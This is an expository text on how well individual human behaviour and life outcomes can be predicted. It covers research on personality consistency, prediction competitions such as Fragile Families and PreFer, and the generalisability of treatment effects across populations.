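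The group average is the best starting forecast when we know nothing else about a person. To do better, a forecaster needs features that capture the differences between people, or repeated observations of the same person. Whether repeated observations help depends on how consistent people are, which psychologists have argued about since the 1920s.

### Do honest children stay honest?

Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May reported one of the first large tests of consistency in *Studies in Deceit* (1928). They gave nearly 11,000 American schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie or steal when the children thought no one would find out. In some tests, pupils marked their own papers after the researchers had secretly recorded the original answers. In others, the children had to place marks inside small circles with their eyes shut, and a very high score meant they had almost certainly peeked. Children also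 reported their own results in athletic contests and did puzzles with coins they could pocket.

The average correlation between one test and another was weak, at about 0.23. If half the children cheated in each test, about 62 of every 100 who cheated in the first would also cheat in the second, compared with 50 if the tests were unrelated. Hartshorne and May concluded that children's honesty is more a collection of habits tied to particular situations than a general trait.

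Children were much more consistent when the situation stayed the same. Copying from an answer key on a test in March correlated at about 0.79 with copying from an answer key on a similar test in October. A teacher who had seen a child do this once could predict fairly well whether the child would do it again, but much less well whether the child would steal a coin.

### Mischel's challenge

Forty years later, the psychologist Walter Mischel made a broader version of this argument in *Personality and Assessment* (1968). After reviewing decades of research on traits such as honesty, dependency and aggression, he found that people's behaviour in one situation usually correlated only weakly with their behaviour in another. Questionnaire scores did little better, typically showing a correlation of between 0.2 and 0.3 with behaviour measured in some other way, a range Mischel called the "personality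 coefficient".

The square of a correlation is the share of variation that a straight-line forecast can explain. With enough data, a correlation of 0.3 therefore gives an out-of-sample R² of about 0.09, and 0.2 gives about 0.04. If personality measures could do no better, they would be almost useless for forecasting individual acts.

Even the best-known effects of situations left most of the variation between people unexplained, although many readers had concluded that situations, rather than traits, must control behaviour. In 1983, David Funder and Daniel Ozer converted the results of several famous experiments on situations into correlations. The experiments included Stanley Milgram's studies of obedience, in which people gave what they believed were electric shocks to a stranger, and studies of whether bystanders help in an emergency. The correlations were around 0.4, so a low correlation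 for traits didn't imply a high one for situations.

### Epstein's reply: average over many occasions

Seymour Epstein argued that the low correlations came from measuring single acts. One act depends on many passing things, such as a headache or a remark at breakfast, which have little to do with the person's usual behaviour. In *The Stability of Behavior* (1979), he reported studies in which students recorded their feelings and behaviour every day for several weeks. The correlation between one day and another was typically below 0.3. When he compared averages over about two weeks with averages over another two weeks, many of the correlations rose to 0.8 or more.

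We can work out why. Suppose each act is the sum of a person's usual level and a deviation specific to that occasion, and that the deviations are unrelated to one another. If two single acts have a correlation of r, then a share r of the variation comes from differences in people's usual levels and the remaining 1 − r comes from the deviations. Averaging k acts leaves the usual levels unchanged but divides the variance of the deviations by k. The correlation between two such averages is therefore

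$$r_k = \frac{r}{r + (1-r)/k} = \frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r}$$

Under the Spearman–Brown formula, Hartshorne and May's correlation of 0.23 implies a correlation of 0.81 between averages of 14 acts, close to what Epstein found for his diaries.

The same reasoning shows how well a person's past average forecasts one new act. That correlation is the square root of r × r_k. For r = 0.23, the results are:

| Past acts averaged | Correlation with another average of the same size | Correlation with one new act |
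|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| 9 | 0.73 | 0.41 |
| 30 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 0.48 |

Averaging a person's past behaviour makes their average over the next month easy to forecast, but it helps much less in forecasting their next act. Even with an unlimited record, the correlation between someone's past average and a single new act can't exceed 0.48, so the average explains at most 23% of the variance in single acts. The other 77% is irreducible error for a forecaster who uses only that average.

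Mischel was therefore right that single acts are hard to predict from other single acts, and Epstein was right that this doesn't mean people lack stable tendencies. *Concerns About Theorizing, Relevance, Generalizability, and Methodology Across Two Crises* quotes Epstein as similarly doubting that laboratory findings, even replicable ones, would be general enough across "minor variations in stimulus conditions" to be useful.

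William Fleeson found the same combination of variable acts and stable averages in *Toward a Structure- and Process-Integrated View of Personality* (2001). Participants reported how they were behaving several times a day for two to three weeks. The typical person's behaviour ranged from quite introverted to quite extraverted, covering nearly the whole scale, but people's averages were almost perfectly stable. On this account, an extravert is someone who acts in an outgoing way more often than other people do, but who may still be silent at a particular dinner.

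### Averaging over occasions or over situations

Epstein's diaries mixed many kinds of situation. Mischel and Philip Peake showed in 1982 that what we average over matters. They observed 63 students at Carleton College in Minnesota and recorded 19 kinds of behaviour related to conscientiousness, such as attending class, handing in work on time and keeping a tidy room.

The average correlation between the same kind of behaviour on two different occasions was 0.29. Averaging over repeated occasions raised this to 0.65, as Epstein would have expected. But averaging raised the correlation between two different kinds of behaviour only from 0.08 to 0.13. Even a long record of a student's punctuality in class was very little help in predicting how tidy the student's room would be.

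The formula explains why the two results are compatible. Averaging over many occasions in one situation cancels the deviations specific to each occasion, but not the effects of the situation itself. A student who is always on time because the class is next door will keep being on time, whether or not they are tidy. To cancel the effects of situations as well, we need to average over many of them. If 19 measures have an average correlation of 0.13 with one another, the average of all 19 should have a correlation of about 0.74 with the average of 19 similar measures. Overall conscientiousness is therefore fairly predictable, even though its individual expressions are not.

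### Patterns of "if this, then that"

Cancelling out the effects of situations discards information if people respond to situations in their own stable ways. Yuichi Shoda, Mischel and Jack Wright tested whether they do in a study published in 1994. They observed 84 children at a summer camp for children with behavioural difficulties, for an average of 167 hours per child over six weeks. Staff recorded what each child did in five kinds of situation: when another child teased or provoked them, when another child approached in a friendly way, and when an adult praised, warned or punished them.

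Two children could be equally aggressive on average and behave very differently. One might lash out when an adult gave a warning but get along with other children, while the other might accept warnings calmly but become aggressive when a child tried to be friendly. For each child, the researchers drew up a profile of how far behaviour in each situation was above or below the group's norm. They then correlated the profile from one half of the observations with the profile from the other half. For verbal aggression, the average correlation was about 0.47. It would have been about zero if the variation around each child's average had been random.

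In 1995, Mischel and Shoda built a theory of personality on these patterns, which they called "if … then …" signatures (if this situation occurs, then this person does that). In this theory, a person's inconsistency across situations is part of what makes them recognisable, and it no longer counts as evidence against personality.

These patterns help a forecaster who has already seen the person in the relevant kind of situation. But staff needed well over a hundred hours of observation per child to describe behaviour in five situations, and a correlation of 0.47 still leaves much of each profile unstable. If no one has observed the person in a particular kind of situation, the forecaster must guess which familiar situation the person will see as most similar.

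### Stability over years

The diary and camp studies covered weeks. Over longer periods, a person's usual level can itself change. Psychologists measure this mainly by giving people the same personality test years apart and correlating their scores, which shows how far people keep their rank relative to one another.

In 2000, Brent Roberts and Wendy DelVecchio combined 152 studies that had tested the same people's personalities more than once. For tests about seven years apart, the correlation between people's earlier and later scores was 0.31 in childhood, 0.54 during the college years, 0.64 at around age thirty and 0.74 between fifty and seventy. In 2022, Wiebke Bleidorn and colleagues updated this work with 189 studies of more than 178,000 people. They also found that stability increased early in life, but it levelled off sooner, in young adulthood.

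Personality test scores are much less stable over half a century than over shorter periods. *Sixteen Going on Sixty-Six* (Damian et al., 2019) compared tests that 1,795 Americans had taken at school with tests they took 50 years later. The average correlation was 0.23, or 0.31 after correcting for measurement error. Even the corrected figure corresponds to an R² of only about 0.10, so knowing how conscientious someone was at sixteen only slightly improves a forecast of how conscientious they will be at sixty-six.

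These correlations also leave out changes that everyone shares. If all the members of a group became more conscientious by the same amount, their ranking would not change and the correlation would be 1, but a forecast that they would stay at their old levels would be wrong for all of them. Damian and colleagues found that average levels moved by about half a standard deviation per trait over the 50 years, mostly toward greater maturity. Because average levels are not stationary, a forecaster needs recent measurements even of people who keep the same rank among their peers.

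### Single acts and long-run averages

These findings cast most doubt on forecasts of a single act in an unfamiliar situation. Mischel and Peake's correlation of 0.08 between single acts of different kinds implies, under the simple model above, that even an unlimited record of someone's average behaviour would give an R² of only about 0.08 for one new act of another kind. A teacher who knows that a pupil is usually honest cannot confidently predict what the pupil will do on finding a wallet. Forecasts are also unreliable when they apply a relationship found across people to a change within one person, unless random assignment or the right features have accounted for the differences between people.

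Forecasts of a person's average over many occasions are much more accurate than forecasts of single acts, provided that the mix of situations stays similar and not too many years pass. With Hartshorne and May's weak correlation of 0.23, the average of 30 past acts predicts the average of the next 30 with an R² of about 0.81. The same teacher could therefore forecast quite well which pupils will cheat most often over the coming year, but would still be unsure who will cheat on Friday.

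## How accurately can one person's future be predicted from rich data?

Researchers who follow a child from birth can record thousands of relevant facts about the child's parents, home, school and health, whereas a teacher knows perhaps a few dozen about each pupil after a year. In 2017 a group of social scientists held a competition to find out how well such a record predicts a child's situation six years later.

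### The Fragile Families Challenge

The data came from the Fragile Families and Child Wellbeing Study, which follows thousands of children born in large American cities around 2000, many of them to unmarried parents. Interviewers spoke to the parents when the child was born and again when the child was one, three, five and nine. By age nine, they were also interviewing the child and the child's teacher, and visiting the home to test vocabulary, measure height and weight, and note the state of the neighbourhood. Social scientists had already published more than 750 articles using these data.

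Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, report how 160 teams fared. Each team received 12,942 variables about each of 4,242 families and had to predict six outcomes at age fifteen:

- the child's school grades
- the child's "grit", or perseverance
- whether the family had been evicted
- the household's material hardship, such as hunger or unpaid bills
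- whether the child's main carer had been laid off
- whether that carer had taken part in job training

The teams could see the outcomes for half of the families. The organisers withheld the other half, using part of it for a public leaderboard and keeping the scores on the rest hidden until the competition closed, so teams could not overfit to those hidden cases. Since every team had the same data and scoring rule, no one could blame poor results across the teams on a single researcher's method.

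The best out-of-sample R² was about 0.2 for grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. With an R² of 0.2, the typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) was still 89% as large as it would have been if the team had guessed the average for everyone. With an R² of 0.05, it was 97% as large.

The organisers also built a simple model with four features: the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education when the child was born, and a measurement at age nine of the outcome or something close to it. The best entries, which could also use the other 12,938 variables, did only slightly better than this model, and many entries did worse.

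The task was also easier than real forecasting. The teams learned from the age-fifteen outcomes of other children in the same study, whereas a school that wants to predict outcomes for today's nine-year-olds has to learn from children who were nine some years ago. The competition did not test the effect of any changes between such groups, known as distribution shift.

### Why the forecasts resembled one another

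The teams used many different techniques but made very similar forecasts. For every outcome, the two most different entries were closer to each other than the best entry was to the truth.

This is expected when the features carry little information, because the best forecasts then all lie close to the overall average. With an R² of 0.2, good forecasts have only a fifth of the variance of the real outcomes. Two such forecasts would typically differ by about 0.63 standard deviations of the outcome even if they were uncorrelated, while each would miss the real outcome by about 0.89. The real entries had a lot in common, because the teams were all looking for the same weak patterns in the same data.

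The teams also made their largest errors on the same families. Every team did badly on children with unusually high or low grades, and on families who had been evicted. Averaging the teams' forecasts gave no substantial improvement, since averaging cancels only the mistakes that differ from one forecast to another. So the choice of technique was not the main problem. But every team had the same variables, so we can't tell from their shared errors whether asking more questions would have supplied the missing information or whether nobody could have known it.

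### Hundreds of other outcomes

Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*, tested whether the organisers' six outcomes were unusually hard to predict. They predicted 484 outcomes at age fifteen from the same study, using up to 15,160 models for each. The median R² was 0.03. For 31% of the outcomes, the chosen model did no better than guessing the average.

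A few outcomes were much easier:

| Outcome at age fifteen | R² |
|---|---|
| Main carer is married to the child's other biological parent | 0.63 |
| Child's height | 0.62 |
| Child's body mass index | 0.59 |
| Household income | 0.53 |

These high scores show that the method could find a strong pattern when there was one. The patterns were usually simple. For height, a model with just two features, the child's sex and their height for their age at nine, did as well as the best of the thousands of complex models. Across all 484 outcomes, the median gain in R² over a single-feature model was 0.01.

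The outcomes at the top of the table change slowly or follow a regular course. Cantrell and colleagues also found that outcomes about parents alone were more predictable than outcomes about the teenagers alone (a median R² of 0.11 against 0.02). This fits the evidence that personality becomes more stable with age, but other differences between the two sets of questions could also explain it. Scores that combined several answers were more predictable than other outcomes (0.06 against 0.02), as Epstein's argument about averaging implies, but the benefit here was small.

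### Interviews with forty families

Lundberg and colleagues went back to 40 of the families and did 114 interviews to find out what the models had missed. They focused on school grades and chose many children who had done much better or much worse than the competition's most accurate entry predicted. The person leading each interview did not know how the child's grades compared with the prediction.

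One of the children, whom the researchers call Charles, attended an online school. He usually worked in the dining room, where his parents could watch him, and he mostly did well. But during the term for which the study recorded his grades, he worked in the basement, where he often played video games instead. His average that term was 1.75 on a scale from 1 to 4, while the model had predicted 3.15. His mother stopped him from working in the basement, and his grades recovered.

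No survey at age nine could have recorded this, because it happened years later. Other events between ages nine and fifteen did more lasting damage. One girl's father died unexpectedly, her mother became depressed, and the girl eventually dropped out of school.

In other cases the relevant facts existed by age nine but nobody had asked about them. One girl got to school every day during a chaotic period at home because an elderly neighbour got her ready. A survey could have included a question about neighbours, but another child might have depended on a landlord or a mentor. The researchers found no short list of extra questions that they thought would have greatly improved the forecasts.

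Sometimes the survey asked the right question too coarsely. At nine, one girl was asked how close she felt to her mother and chose the lowest option, "not very close". In the interview she described physical fights and being thrown out of the house. Her survey answer did not distinguish her from every other child who ticked that box, and the model predicted an average of 2.71 when she got 1.25.

All of these add to the irreducible error. Lundberg and colleagues argue that the learning error was probably large too, because there were few children relative to the number of features. Even if an expert cut the 12,942 features to the 1,000 most promising and allowed only combinations of two at a time, the model would still have to estimate 500,500 quantities from 2,121 children.

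The interviews can't show how much each source contributed. Someone who knows the outcome can usually find an event that seems to explain it, and other children may have played games in a basement and still got good grades. Forty families are enough to show what kinds of things a survey misses, but not how much measuring them would improve accuracy.

### Predicting deaths from the records of a whole country

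Government records can cover everyone in a country, so they should help if a shortage of cases was the main difficulty. *Using sequences of life-events to predict human lives* (Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues, 2024) used Danish registers covering about six million people to build a model called life2vec. The registers list dated events such as a new job, a change of income or a hospital diagnosis.

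The model represents a life as a text. Each event becomes a short sentence of invented words. One sentence might stand for a manager's job in banking in the town of Køge at a certain salary. A transformer, the kind of network behind modern language models, first learns general patterns by predicting hidden words and whether events are in the right order. The researchers then train it further on one particular question. In the first stage, it learned the correct order of 100 income levels, although it started with no information about what any of them meant.

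The main test was to use people's records from 2008 to 2015 to predict which of those aged 35 to 65 would die in the four years after 1 January 2016. Savcisens and colleagues scored the forecasts with a version of the Matthews correlation, which compares yes-or-no forecasts with what happened and is 1 for perfect forecasts and 0 for guessing. Their version allows for people who emigrated or vanished from the records. life2vec scored 0.41, 11% better than older methods such as life tables and simpler networks.

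life2vec also predicted how people answered some personality questions. The 2023 preprint *Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives* lists four of these questions, including whether people often speak on behalf of a group. The model scored higher than a simpler network on all four, but the difference was statistically significant for only two. The researchers concluded that much of the model's versatility came from the data rather than the transformer.

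The life2vec researchers contrasted their results with the Fragile Families Challenge, writing that "accurate individual predictions are indeed possible". The contrast looks smaller when the scores are put on a similar scale. Squaring life2vec's score of 0.41 gives 0.17, so its forecasts accounted for roughly 17% of the variation in who died, compared with about 20% for grades in the Challenge. Deaths and grades are too different for an exact comparison, but both scores are far below 1. life2vec's clearest success was that it predicted deaths better than other methods did.

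### Predicting births in the Netherlands

The most direct test of whether small samples are to blame for poor predictions is a Dutch competition called Predicting Fertility (PreFer). Participants tried to predict which residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023, using data from 2020 or earlier. *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) reports the full results from 147 participants.

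The participants worked with two sources. One was a survey that covered health, values, relationships and whether people intended to have children, but the researchers knew the outcome for only 1,382 respondents. The other was the national registers, which contain decades of detail about the work, income, housing and families of nearly six million people, but don't record what those people want.

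The organisers scored the forecasts with a measure called F1, which combines two percentages. Precision is the share of people predicted to have a child who really did, and recall is the share of people who had a child whom the model had picked out. F1 is their harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

It runs from 0 to 1, and it is high only if both percentages are.

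| | Survey | Registers |
|---|---|---|
| People with known outcomes used for training | 987 | about 4 million |
| Share who had a child | 22% | 15% |
| Precision of best model | 91% | 55% |
| Recall of best model | 66% | 64% |
| F1 of best model | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| F1 of a simple model using age, family and education | 0.25 | 0.19 |

Out of 1,000 people in the registers, about 150 had a child. The best model would have correctly identified around 96 of them, missed 54, and wrongly predicted a child for about 79 other people.

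The register model still scored lower, even though it had some 4,000 times as many cases. This is partly because births were more common among the survey respondents, which makes a high F1 easier to get. When Sivak and colleagues adjusted the share of births in both the training and the test data to the registers' 15%, the survey model's score fell to 0.63. The small remaining gap could be due to chance, since the original test group had only 395 people. But when the researchers tested both models on the same survey respondents, the register model again had larger errors.

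Sivak and Stulp (2026), in *Are births predictable with linked survey and register data?*, also retrained the best register model on samples of different sizes. With a sample as small as the survey's, its F1 was 0.50, lower than with four million people. But nearly all the improvement came from the first 100,000 people, and they conclude that small samples are unlikely to be the main reason for the modest accuracy.

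That conclusion is well supported for births. It is less certain for grades in the Fragile Families data, where 2,121 training cases may well have been too few. The survey model in PreFer improved little after about 1,000 cases, but it had a very strong predictor in people's answers about whether and when they intended to have children. A model using only those answers scored 0.64, and just 38% of the survey entries beat it. Nobody has found a question for nine-year-olds that predicts their future grades comparably well.

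PreFer also tested life2vec's approach on a new problem. One team trained a transformer on sequences of life events from the Dutch registers, and another adapted a large language model to plain-language descriptions of people's lives. Both scored 0.57, just below the winning model's 0.59. The winner used an older, simpler technique that combines many decision trees. These scores suggest that modelling a life as a sequence of events has no general advantage, though they don't contradict the Danish results on mortality.

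*LifeSentence* (2026) introduces a language model adapted to survey histories of about 65,000 people. It outperformed traditional models across 18 tasks, so the approach seems usable without a whole country's records. But life2vec's results illustrate that a model can outperform others and still be wrong about many individuals.

### How much of the error is chance?

Yan and Rahal object to the way researchers discuss results like these. They distinguish epistemic error, which comes from a lack of knowledge, from aleatoric error, which comes from pure chance. Epistemic error can arise because the model has the wrong form, features are missing or badly measured, or the outcome is badly measured. The remaining error would be chance only if all of these problems were eliminated, and they think nobody can know when that has happened. They allow that life trajectories "may be trivial to predict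 in the future".

One PreFer result supports them strongly. To a forecaster who has only the registers, two women of the same age, income and family situation look identical, so if only one has a baby, the difference looks like luck. The survey shows that much of this apparent luck comes from differences in what the women intended. Adding the register model's forecasts to the survey model raised its F1 from 0.63 to 0.68 among people with both kinds of data, reducing error that neither source could have removed alone.

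PreFer also includes an attempt to estimate how well a model would predict if it had every relevant fact except how chance would turn out, which Yan and Rahal say can't be done. Sivak and colleagues simulated a population in which only age, having a partner, wanting a child and chance mattered. Everyone who had a partner and wanted a child started trying at once. One couple might conceive in the first month and an identical couple only in the third year, too late to count. Some pregnancies ended in miscarriage, and some contraception failed. Biologists have measured how often these things happen, so the researchers could calculate how accurate such a model would be.

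The highest possible F1 depends on how many births come from failed contraception. If the figure is 1%, the limit is about 0.94 for the survey and 0.96 for the registers. If it is 17%, which would mean that every unplanned birth in the Netherlands was a random failure, the limits fall to 0.86 and 0.88. The register model fell short of a perfect score by 0.41, and these chance events alone would explain only 0.04 to 0.12 of that, so most of its error must have other causes.

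The limits could be revised up or down. Sivak and colleagues accept that genes and environmental exposures may explain some of what they treated as luck, which would raise the limit. Their simulation also leaves out many chance events, such as separation, illness and changes of mind, and including these would probably lower it. Yan and Rahal are therefore right that no one has measured pure chance, but their argument goes too far if it means that we can say nothing about where the limit lies. To predict the month of conception, a forecaster would need to know about events inside cells that no survey or register is likely to record, so anyone making forecasts now has to treat those events as chance.

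Researchers can estimate the limit on how well births can be predicted because they know the monthly odds of conceiving. No one knows the odds of the events that changed the grades of the children in the interviews, so an R² of 0.2 for grades might be close to the limit or far below it.

### Heterogeneity, chance and poor measurement

Salganik and colleagues consider two interpretations of such low scores: social scientists may not understand what affects people's lives, or prediction may be a poor measure of understanding. A simple calculation supports the second, at least for rare events. Suppose that half of all families have a 4% risk of eviction and the other half a 12% risk, and that a model correctly identifies which families are in each group. A housing charity would want to know about this threefold difference in risk. But most families in both groups will not be evicted, and the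 model's R² is only about 0.02. A low score for individuals is therefore compatible with large, well-understood differences between groups.

Poor measurement of the outcome also lowers the score. All six outcomes in the Challenge were self-reported. If a fifth of the variation in grades came from children reporting them wrongly, even a model that predicted every child's true grades exactly could not get an R² above 0.8. But correcting for that much misreporting would raise the best result for grades only from 0.19 to about 0.24. Misreporting could be the whole explanation only if it made up about 80% of the variation, which is hard to believe.

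Heterogeneity is the hardest to identify. Suppose that a separation between parents raises the grades of half the children by 0.3 points, because it ends years of conflict, and lowers the grades of the other half by the same amount. The average effect is zero, so a model without data on conflict at home can't use separation to predict grades. Now suppose that all the children are alike, and chance events after the separation decide whether their grades rise or fall. With one set of grades per child, the two situations produce the same data and therefore the same R². If researchers then add a question about conflict at home and the forecasts improve, they have found heterogeneity. If the forecasts don't improve, the cause may be chance or a difference between the children that no one has asked about.

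## Do findings from one population or setting hold in another?

If conflict at home determines whether parents' separation raises or lowers a child's grades, the average effect of separation depends on what share of the children studied had parents who fought. Conflict is then a moderator, a characteristic of a person or setting that changes the size or direction of an effect. Two researchers could find opposite effects of separation and both be right about the children they studied.

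### Reweighting an average

Suppose a reading programme raises test scores by 10 points in type A children and does nothing for type B children. A researcher tests it in a city where 80% of the children are type A and finds an average gain of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8 points. Officials in a town where only 20% of the children are type A buy the programme expecting the same gain, but the average rises by only 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 0 = 2 points. The study was accurate for the city, but testing ten times as many city children would not have made it a better guide to the programme's effect in the town.

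The town could have made a better forecast if the researcher had reported the results for each type. It would multiply each type's effect by that type's share of its own children:

$$\text{effect in new population} = \sum_z (\text{effect in group } z \text{ in the study}) \times (\text{share of group } z \text{ in the new population})$$

Demographers have adjusted averages to account for differences between populations for about a century. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, work out when this is legitimate. In their main example, researchers run a randomised trial in Los Angeles and want to know the treatment's effect in New York, where people are older on average. They can reweight the Los Angeles results by New York's ages, but only if the effect within each age group is the same in both cities. Random assignment doesn't guarantee this assumption of invariance, because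 it only makes the treated and untreated people within Los Angeles alike.

The assumption can fail if the groups are badly chosen. Suppose the treatment adds 10 points in older people and nothing in younger ones, but the researchers recorded language skill instead of age. In Los Angeles half the people are older, and only they are skilled, so the trial shows an effect of 10 in skilled people and 0 in everyone else. In New York 80% of people are skilled, so reweighting by skill gives a forecast of 8. If New York has more skilled people because 80% of its people are older, 8 is correct. But if New Yorkers acquire the skill at a younger age and only half of them are older, the true average effect is 5, the same as in Los Angeles, and the reweighted forecast is worse than the unadjusted Los Angeles result.

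The records of skill look identical in the two cases. Pearl and Bareinboim conclude that we can't determine which formula to use from data on the two populations alone, because we also need to know what makes the populations differ.

Another mistake is to group people by something the treatment changes, such as cholesterol measured after patients take a heart drug. If researchers do this, the weights should come from the cholesterol levels of New Yorkers who take the drug, and even then the method works only if the drug's effect on cholesterol is the only difference between the cities.

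The study must also include some people from every group in the new population. *Overlap violations in external validity* (2024) examines this problem using a trial of cash grants for poor and unemployed young adults in northern Uganda. Researchers can reweight the trial's results by age, gender, education and possessions to estimate the grants' effect in the rest of the region. But the trial included only applications that had passed a screening. If some kinds of people never applied or passed the screening, the trial has no results for them, so reweighting cannot show how the grants would affect them.

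### Do varying effects explain failed replications?

In *Behavioural science is unlikely to change the world without a heterogeneity revolution*, Bryan, Tipton and Yeager (2021) argue that most programmes designed to change behaviour affect some people more than others. Researchers usually test these programmes on whoever is easy to recruit, so the average effect should be expected to differ between studies. Bryan and colleagues imagine several studies of one programme. The first samples responsive people in ideal conditions and finds a large effect, while a later one happens to sample unresponsive people and finds roughly none. Most readers would call the later study a failed replication and suspect that the original result was a fluke, although both studies accurately measured the effect in the people they sampled.

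The company Opower sends households a comparison of their energy use with their neighbours'. In 17 experiments on about 600,000 households, the comparison reduced energy use by 2% on average. When Opower expanded to another 8 million households, the average effect was much smaller. With samples this large, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. The economist Hunt Allcott analysed both sets of data and found that the first communities to join had been unusually wealthy and environmentally minded. Their residents had larger homes and easy savings to make, such as heating the swimming pool less.

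Researchers can rarely trace a decline this well. Bryan and colleagues cite a review of 154 studies of "nudges", small changes to how people are offered a choice. Of these studies, 98% used convenience samples, and only 18% reported even minimal information about possible moderators, which researchers need to reweight the results.

Effects also shrink when the original result was too high by chance, and this would happen even if the study were repeated in the same population. *Generalisability*, a guide to interpreting trials, describes a comparison by DellaVigna and Linos (2022) between nudges published in academic journals and 126 trials run by two American nudge units. The published nudges raised take-up by 8.7 percentage points on average, and the units' nudges by 1.4. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication, because small studies that happen to find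 large effects are more likely to reach a journal. Differences between the nudges account for most of the rest.

### The national growth mindset experiment

Bryan and colleagues' main evidence is a study designed to find moderators, which Yeager, Hanselman and colleagues (2019) report in *A national experiment reveals where a growth mindset improves achievement*. A growth mindset is the belief that people can develop their intellectual abilities. The experiment covered 12,490 students aged 14 to 15 in 65 American public schools, chosen to represent the country. A computer randomly assigned each student to one of two versions of an online course with two 25-minute sessions. One version compared the brain to a muscle that grows stronger with hard work, and the other taught students about the brain without this message.

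The researchers focused on the 6,320 students whose earlier grades were in the lower half of their school. The growth mindset version raised their average end-of-year grade by 0.10 points on a four-point scale. It also reduced the share with a D or F average (below 2.0) from 46% to 41%.

The effect varied between schools, with an estimated standard deviation of 0.09 points. If the school effects follow a bell curve centred on 0.10, the effect would be between 0.01 and 0.19 in about two-thirds of schools and negative in about one in eight. A headteacher would therefore want to know what kind of school benefits.

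Yeager and colleagues preregistered two moderators, the first of which was the school's overall achievement. The course improved grades less in high-achieving schools, perhaps because these schools already had the resources to stop students failing. The researchers had also thought it might do little in the lowest-achieving schools, where the teaching might not be good enough for students to make use of it. They found no clear sign of this but had too little data on those schools to rule it out.

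The second moderator was how willing a student's peers were to take on hard problems. The researchers measured this by letting students choose between easy and hard maths problems and counting the hard ones chosen by those who had taken the ordinary course. In low- and medium-achieving schools, the growth mindset course raised grades by 0.18 points where peers were most willing. The course could easily have helped most where classmates discouraged effort instead.

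These results improve a headteacher's forecast, but the researchers didn't assign peer norms at random. Schools where students choose hard problems may also have better teachers or calmer classrooms, and one of these could be the real moderator. Peer norms would then be like language skill in the New York example, and might not predict the course's effect in another country. Yeager and colleagues acknowledge that they can't draw causal conclusions about the norms.

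Two later reviews of growth mindset trials disagree about moderators, the factors that change the size of an effect. *Individual Responses versus Aggregate Group-Level Results* reports that one review, by Burnette and colleagues, found an effect on academic performance of 0.14 standard deviations in the groups the researchers had expected to benefit most, and 0.04 in other students. According to *Growth mindset and socioeconomic inequality in academic achievement across seventy-three PISA countries*, that review also predicted that future programmes could have effects anywhere from −0.08 to 0.35. In the other review, Macnamara and Burgoyne found an average effect of 0.05, which was not statistically significant after a correction for selective publication. They found no meaningful moderators and attributed most of the apparent benefit to poor study design and bias.

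### How much of the variation is noise?

Von Hippel and Schuetze (2025), in *How Not to Fool Ourselves About Heterogeneity of Treatment Effects*, accept that some effects really do vary. Lithium, for example, helps about two-thirds of people with bipolar disorder, who make up around 1% of the population, and has no benefit for the other 99%. But they think that researchers report far more variation than exists, because estimates of an effect will differ between groups even when the true effect is the same in all of them:

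$$V = \tau^2 + \sigma^2$$

Here V is the variance of the estimated effects, τ² is the variance of the true effects, and σ² is the variance due to estimation error.

In a comparison of 92 teacher-training programmes in Texas, the best and worst seemed to raise or lower pupils' reading scores by nearly 0.2 standard deviations, and seven differed significantly from the average. But with 92 tests at the usual 5% threshold, we would expect four or five significant results even if all the programmes were identical. Only about a quarter of the variance in the estimates reflected real differences between programmes. The true effects had a standard deviation of about 0.02 on the same scale, so a programme that really raised scores by 0.2 would be ten of these smaller standard deviations above average. The data covered more than 200,000 pupils, but half the programmes had fewer than 30 teachers each.

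The same problem affects comparisons between two groups. In Project STAR, an experiment in Tennessee, small classes raised kindergarten reading scores by 0.31 standard deviations for black children and 0.15 for white children. Von Hippel and Schuetze tested this difference directly and found that one at least as large would occur by chance about 12% of the time if the true effects were equal. Many researchers had concluded that small classes help black children more, but later reductions in class size in California and Florida did not help black children more than others.

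Most studies are too small to detect moderators. Von Hippel and Schuetze cite an estimate that a typical psychology study has only an 18% chance of detecting a moderator that changes an effect by 0.2 standard deviations, and the typical published moderator changes it by 0.05. Suppose researchers test five false moderators for every real one, with a 5% chance of a false positive on each false one. For each real moderator tested, they will find on average 0.18 true results and 5 × 0.05 = 0.25 false ones, so 58% of their discoveries will be false. In four large projects that repeated published studies, about half of the average effects held up, but only one in five of the moderators did.

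The growth mindset experiment avoids the worst of these problems because it was large and the researchers chose their moderators beforehand. But the evidence that peer norms matter is still not very strong. If the norms made no difference, a pattern at least as clear would appear about 2.9% of the time. Yeager and colleagues also tested a third moderator, students' private beliefs about intelligence, which they expected to make no difference. If we count all three tests, the stricter of the two corrections that von Hippel and Schuetze recommend raises the 2.9% to 5.8%, just above the usual 5% limit, while the more lenient one keeps it just below.

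### Comparing the same programme across sites

Chance error cannot explain most of the variation in results between studies of international development programmes. The economist Eva Vivalt collected 635 evaluations of 20 types of programme, including microfinance, school meals and bed nets. According to Vivalt's 2019 presentation of the results, chance error in the individual studies accounted for only 9% of the variation.

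One study can be used to predict whether another study of the same kind of programme will find a positive or a negative effect. In the published results of *Generalisability*, this prediction would be right 61% of the time for the typical programme and outcome, compared with 50% for a coin toss. A prediction of the effect's size would typically be wrong by about 249%. Vivalt's 2019 figures were slightly better, at 67% for direction and 215% for the error in size.

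Some programmes had much more consistent effects than others. In the 2019 analysis, predictions of an effect's direction were right at least 90% of the time for bed nets and malaria, and for conditional cash payments and school enrolment. For microfinance, they were only slightly better than a coin toss on most outcomes. *How Much Can We Generalize From Impact Evaluations?* (Vivalt, 2020) also found that government programmes had smaller effects than those run by academics or charities. A government that expands a charity's successful pilot should therefore expect a smaller effect than the pilot had.

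Psychologists have found much less variation when they repeat exactly the same experiment in many places. *Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and colleagues, 2018) repeated 28 published experiments with 15,305 people in 36 countries and territories, running each one in about half of its 125 samples. Fifteen of the 28 findings held up. Eleven varied between samples by more than chance would explain, though mostly only slightly. The standard deviation of the true effects exceeded 0.2 for only one finding and was around 0.1 for eight others.

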